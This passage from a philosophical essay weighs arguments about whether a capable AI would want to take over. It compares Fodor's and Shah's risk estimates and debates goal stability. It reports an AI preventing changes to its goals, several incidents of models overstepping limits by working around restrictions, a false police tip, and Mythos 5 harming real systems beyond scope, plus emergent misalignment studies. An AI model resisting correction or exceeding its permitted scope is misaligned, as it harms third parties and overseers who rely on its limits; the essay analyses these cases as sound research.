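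The test is harsh because a single drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. The choices mostly followed a clear trend. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair,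 the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task. The researchers leave open the possibility that the models were guessing what each kind of writing called for.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models, the estimated number of rankings behind such moral choices ranged from 1 to almost 5. This seems to support Fodor's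 suggestion that an agent can have several final goals, though some of the variety may come from muddled knowledge. For one model, it also took almost 5 rankings to explain answers about which American city has more people, where values should play no part.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that people are inconsistent too, so a fair test would ask humans and models the same questions. Even so, the models can do a wide range of intellectual work without a single precise ranking of outcomes, which supports Fodor's claim that intelligence doesn't require one. However, the studies mostly record choices between short descriptions, and developers could still build an agent that pursues one objective over months.

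### How much the motive matters to Fodor's estimate

In his 2020 estimate, Fodor gave a 0.1 chance that an AI able to take over would have a reason to do so. If r stands for that chance, his calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.1 × r × 0.1 = 0.005r

| Chance of a reason to take over (r) | Estimated risk | Ord's 0.1 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Fodor) | 0.0005 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 40 |
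| 1 | 0.005 | 20 |

Fodor's doubts about motive therefore lower his estimate tenfold. But even if every AI capable of taking over wanted to, his estimate would be a twentieth of Ord's, because he also thinks an AI is unlikely to gain that much power or keep it permanently.

Fodor treats these factors as roughly independent, which is doubtful. An AI that wanted control because it was maximising a fixed function would also have a reason to keep it, so his 0.1 for permanence looks too low in such cases. With both factors at 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.0125, an eighth of Ord's.

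Shah replied with his own estimates. He put the chance of a motive at 0.3 for a single AI taking over, and reached a total risk of about 1%. He thought it more likely that many AI systems would take power together, and in that case he put the chance of a motive at about 0.1, the same as Fodor's. His total was still about 8%, 160 times Fodor's, mainly because he thought AI systems that wanted control would almost certainly get it and keep it.

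## Whether understanding and reflection would change an AI's goals

In Part 3 of his 2018 series, Fodor gives two more reasons to doubt that a capable AI would want to take over, one about common sense and the other about how people change their goals.

### Common sense and literal instructions

Many of Bostrom's cautionary examples resemble one in which programmers ask a machine to make people happy, and it takes control of people's brains to stimulate the pleasure centres directly. Fodor thinks anyone could see that this is an absurd way to carry out the request. Common sense is a human cognitive ability, he argues, so a machine with Intelligence(1) has it by definition, and he can't see why it would act as if it had none.

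Shah replied in the comments that a program can know about common sense and still choose its actions by maximising a function. For example, a machine could have one component that models the world, including what the programmers meant by "happy", and another that picks actions. The second component would use the world model to predict how much pleasure-centre activity each plan would produce, then pick the plan with the most. If asked, the machine could correctly explain that nobody wanted this, but that fact would not affect which plan it picked. Shah thinks common sense does affect how people choose, but in 2018 nobody knew how to build a machine that worked the same way.

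Shah added a comparison with evolution. If people found out that someone had created the world and set evolution going to produce organisms that reproduce as much as possible, they would know what their sex drive was "for". He doubts that they would give up birth control as a result.

The comparison shows that people can understand a designer's purpose without wanting to serve it. It supports the idea of a machine with one fixed function less strongly, because people who use birth control are balancing many aims, as Fodor expects a capable mind to do.

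Like Fodor, Shah predicted that advanced AI would interpret instructions sensibly, but he expected this only because people would work to make it do so. If Fodor is right, that work is largely unnecessary, because an AI gains common sense as it becomes more capable.

Fodor gave two answers. The first was his point that function-maximising techniques have a poor record, though he granted that this didn't prove they would never reach human-level AI. Shah replied that earlier researchers had far less computing power. Fodor's second answer was that other parts of Bostrom's argument need a broad intelligence that would include common sense. This misses the point, because Shah had already allowed that the machine might have common sense.

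Later events support Shah's view. Reinforcement learning, the main technique in dispute, is now a stage in training commercial language models, as the philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Anthropic has described security exercises in which its models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Fodor could still point to the role of imitation in training. Language models first learn by imitating human text, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, credits imitation with the vast majority of their abilities. If Byrnes is right, recent progress doesn't show that reward maximisation would have achieved it alone.

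Imitation may also explain why chatbots usually interpret instructions as intended. Byrnes gives the example of asking Anthropic's coding assistant to make sure a file has no memory leaks. Deleting all the code would technically satisfy the request, but the assistant normally won't do it. He doesn't expect the same good sense from agents that learn mainly from reward, which he regards as a profoundly different class of algorithm.

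Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point about training in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Developers might train a system on examples of people responding to requests, or reward it when its response pleases them. Either method would teach it how people ordinarily interpret commands, and Garfinkel has trouble seeing how this would produce a machine that takes them literally. His optimism, like Shah's, depends on what developers do. He accepts that a system could in principle pursue a bizarre goal very effectively, and he rejects the quick argument that anything so intelligent must know better than to make paperclips.

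### Why an agent might protect its goals

Fodor's second claim is that reflective agents revise what they want. People change religions or move between radically opposed political ideologies, and whole branches of philosophy are devoted to what is worth valuing. He sees no reason why a superintelligence would be less willing to change its goals.

Bostrom's reason for expecting an AI to keep its final goals is goal-content integrity. The reasoning is the same as for Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which keeps its goal because switching would mean fewer paperclips. It also gives an agent a reason to stop anyone else from altering its final goals. The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns something useful.

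Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Others can see its goals. An agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that would otherwise fail for lack of trust.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
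- Part of its goal takes up memory or processing power but is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, so it drops that part.

In each case the change serves the agent's existing goals. A religious convert seems instead to decide that the old goal was mistaken.

Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, so some apparent changes of goal are really changes of belief. But he accepts that people sometimes change the goals themselves. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they feel nothing for it yet and don't like children. They may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes that love. Bostrom also notes that people's goals can conflict, which gives them a reason to revise some.

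Fodor could best build his case on that last explanation. Unlike an agent with one consistent goal, an agent with several conflicting goals might have to give one up, and its present goals might not determine which. Researchers have found inconsistent preferences in language models, which suggests that an AI could start out with conflicting goals.

Fodor considers another explanation for conversion, that everyone's real final goal is happiness and only how they pursue it changes. He doubts this because religious and political ideologues often act for causes that do nothing for their own happiness, unless "happiness" is defined so broadly that it covers everything. He adds that even if the explanation were true, people can completely change their minds about what would make them happy, and in practice this changes their goals.

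Dung offers defenders of the orthogonality thesis two other replies. One is to treat basic biological drives as people's final goals. This keeps final goals stable, since a person may change religion but doesn't decide to stop needing food or air. But knowing someone's basic drives may not be enough to predict what they will do. Hunger strikers, for example, still feel hungry and refuse to eat. The other reply is that intelligence and final goals may be independent in an AI even if they aren't in a person. That is only a possibility unless something about how developers build AI supports it.

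### Whether resistance to change is true by definition

A commenter whom Fodor addresses as Zeke called it "tautologically true" that agents have a motive not to change their final goals, because this follows from what a goal is. He wrote that a programmer could give an AI a particular goal function "and that will be all there is to it".

Fodor disagreed, saying that everything depends on what "motivation" and "final goal" mean. He allowed that Zeke might be right about a narrow AI, or even a highly competent one. But he argued that an AI that matched people in every cognitive activity could reflect on its goals, because people can, so its motivation would involve more than the function its programmers wrote.

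Zeke's claim needs more than a definition. An agent has a reason to protect its desire for paperclips only if it cares about future paperclips, expects a change of goal to result in fewer of them, and gains nothing more valuable from the change. Bostrom's exceptions, in which changing goals serves the agent better, would be impossible if the claim were true by definition. Zeke could save the claim by defining an agent's final goal as whatever stays the same through all these changes, but that definition would apply equally to a person who had left a church, and it would give no reason to expect a machine to go on behaving as before. An agent with a motive to resist change may also still fail, just as people who dread losing their faith sometimes lose it.

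Fodor's reply is incomplete, because being able to reflect on a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to change it. Dung, like Häggström, thinks a machine that wanted only paperclips could reconsider that goal and still have no reason to drop it. The objection assumes a machine with a single final goal, an assumption Fodor disputes, but he still needs to explain what would prompt a machine to revise its goals.

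Some philosophers think moral judgement itself would change an AI's goals, because anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung answers that this is a view about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine declared that killing was wrong and then killed people without hesitation, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said, but no one would be any safer.

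### Whether the new goals would be better

Fodor also told Zeke that an AI could change its goals either by rejecting one and choosing another or by reinterpreting the one it had. An AI that reinterpreted "make people happy" might behave quite differently while still believing it was following its original instructions.

Zeke pointed out that Bostrom worries about this. The machine that stimulates people's pleasure centres is also following an interpretation of "make people happy". Reflection could lead it towards that interpretation or away from it.

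Fodor agreed that alignment would still be a problem if an AI's goals could change. He was arguing only against the idea that they never would. This claim is easier to defend, but it is less reassuring than his talk of absurd goals suggests. People convert to violent ideologies as well as away from them, and an AI that started with good values could also reason its way out of them. If goals can change, a bad goal is less certain to last forever, which is relevant to Fodor's low estimate for permanent control, but an AI could still do great harm before its goals changed.

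### Learning goals and abilities together

Garfinkel has a different objection to the idea of a clever machine whose goal is chosen separately. He thinks developers usually produce a system's goals and abilities in the same process. For example, a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and cuts off the current. Fitting the strip gives the thermostat both its apparent goal of keeping the temperature steady and the ability to do so. A reinforcement learner at first behaves almost at random. As its developers give it feedback, it becomes more skilful and also starts to look as if it is trying to achieve something.

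His main example is a robot that cleans houses. Suppose its developers write a simple reward function that gives a higher score for less dust. In simulation, the robot rips open cushions to reach the dust inside and throws out dusty valuables. The developers can add more conditions, but they will struggle to write down exactly what counts as rubbish. They might have to let the robot learn from human feedback or from watching people clean. Until they find a method that works, they won't have a robot anyone would want to use, so progress on giving the robot the right goals limits how soon they can release a capable one.

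This supports Fodor's suspicion that intelligence and goals are not separate in practice, without requiring the machine to reflect. But it depends on people noticing mistakes. Torn cushions are obvious, but the damage from a bad city plan might take decades to appear. Garfinkel describes an "unhappy valley" in which methods are good enough to produce a system that seems to have the right goals but not to ensure that it does. He adds that someone who wanted to cause destruction might finish building a system that everyone else would abandon.

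Byrnes's model of the brain supports the opposite view. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. Older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In his view, all human desires, even for justice, come directly or indirectly from that reward function. A programmer who built an AI the same way would have to write its reward function, and could make it reward anything.

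If Byrnes is right, human conversions are weak evidence about machines. People may revise their values through reflection because social instincts make them care about fairness or about what others think of them. A machine with different rewards could reflect just as well and arrive at different values. His model still allows learned goals to change, so it doesn't imply that an AI would keep a particular goal forever.

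Byrnes points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting, and he expects the same to hold for people. He also says that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would make random moves forever and never begin to pursue justice. This shows that such a program needs some reward to learn from, but not that any reward would be enough. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligence's wide abilities with many different reward functions. If they couldn't, those abilities would put some limits on its goals. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject Byrnes's starting point, because they think the cortex contains specialised abilities from birth.

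### Narrow training that changes values broadly

Experiments on language models show how closely training can tie a model's goals to the other things it learns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

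When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model treats the training examples as evidence about the sort of author who would produce them, and then writes like that author on every subject. The 2026 paper found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that seems to be responsible for this change. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the code produced it.

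Other training data can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty reduced the misaligned rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

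*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. It found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in the kinds they showed, a pattern that doesn't look like one final goal replacing another.

These results count against Zeke's idea that programmers can simply install a goal, and they fit Garfinkel's view that goals and abilities develop together. But they also give Bostrom some support. The two insecure-code models were trained on the same code but ended up with very different values, so learning to write that code didn't determine their values. Training also changed the models for the worse, with no sign that they had reflected on anything.

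### When a model understands a limit

Shah's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it can now be partly tested. In simulations, Anthropic has seen models pursue their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action outside simulations, including working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". These cases support Shah's distinction, though getting around a barrier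 doesn't prove that a model understood why it was there.

The false tip in Fortune's title is a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police made-up information about an unsolved killing during an automated test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on random webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned actions such as logging in and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". Most people would not have needed a rule against sending the police a false tip. The case shows that a model can write fluently about a murder inquiry and still lack the good sense not to interfere in it. Fodor could fairly answer that his claim about Intelligence(1) doesn't cover Haiku 4.5, because it doesn't have the full range of human abilities.

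Better evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic reported in September 2026, after its models had taken harmful actions against real systems during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it to them. Researchers restarted the models partway through the exercises and altered the evidence that the systems were real. When this evidence was clearer, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is close to what Shah described, since the model's assessment of harm changed with little effect on its choices.

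Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour gives Fodor more support. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it significantly less often. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits, so these were not simple cases of a model ignoring an order. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

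The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The behaviour was therefore not a one-off accident, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the model knew where the limits were.

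Anthropic later tested several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ. In a separate test, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made models less likely to interpret evidence in ways that excused their actions. This favours Shah's explanation over Fodor's, because the improvement came from training aimed at the problem, not just from greater ability.
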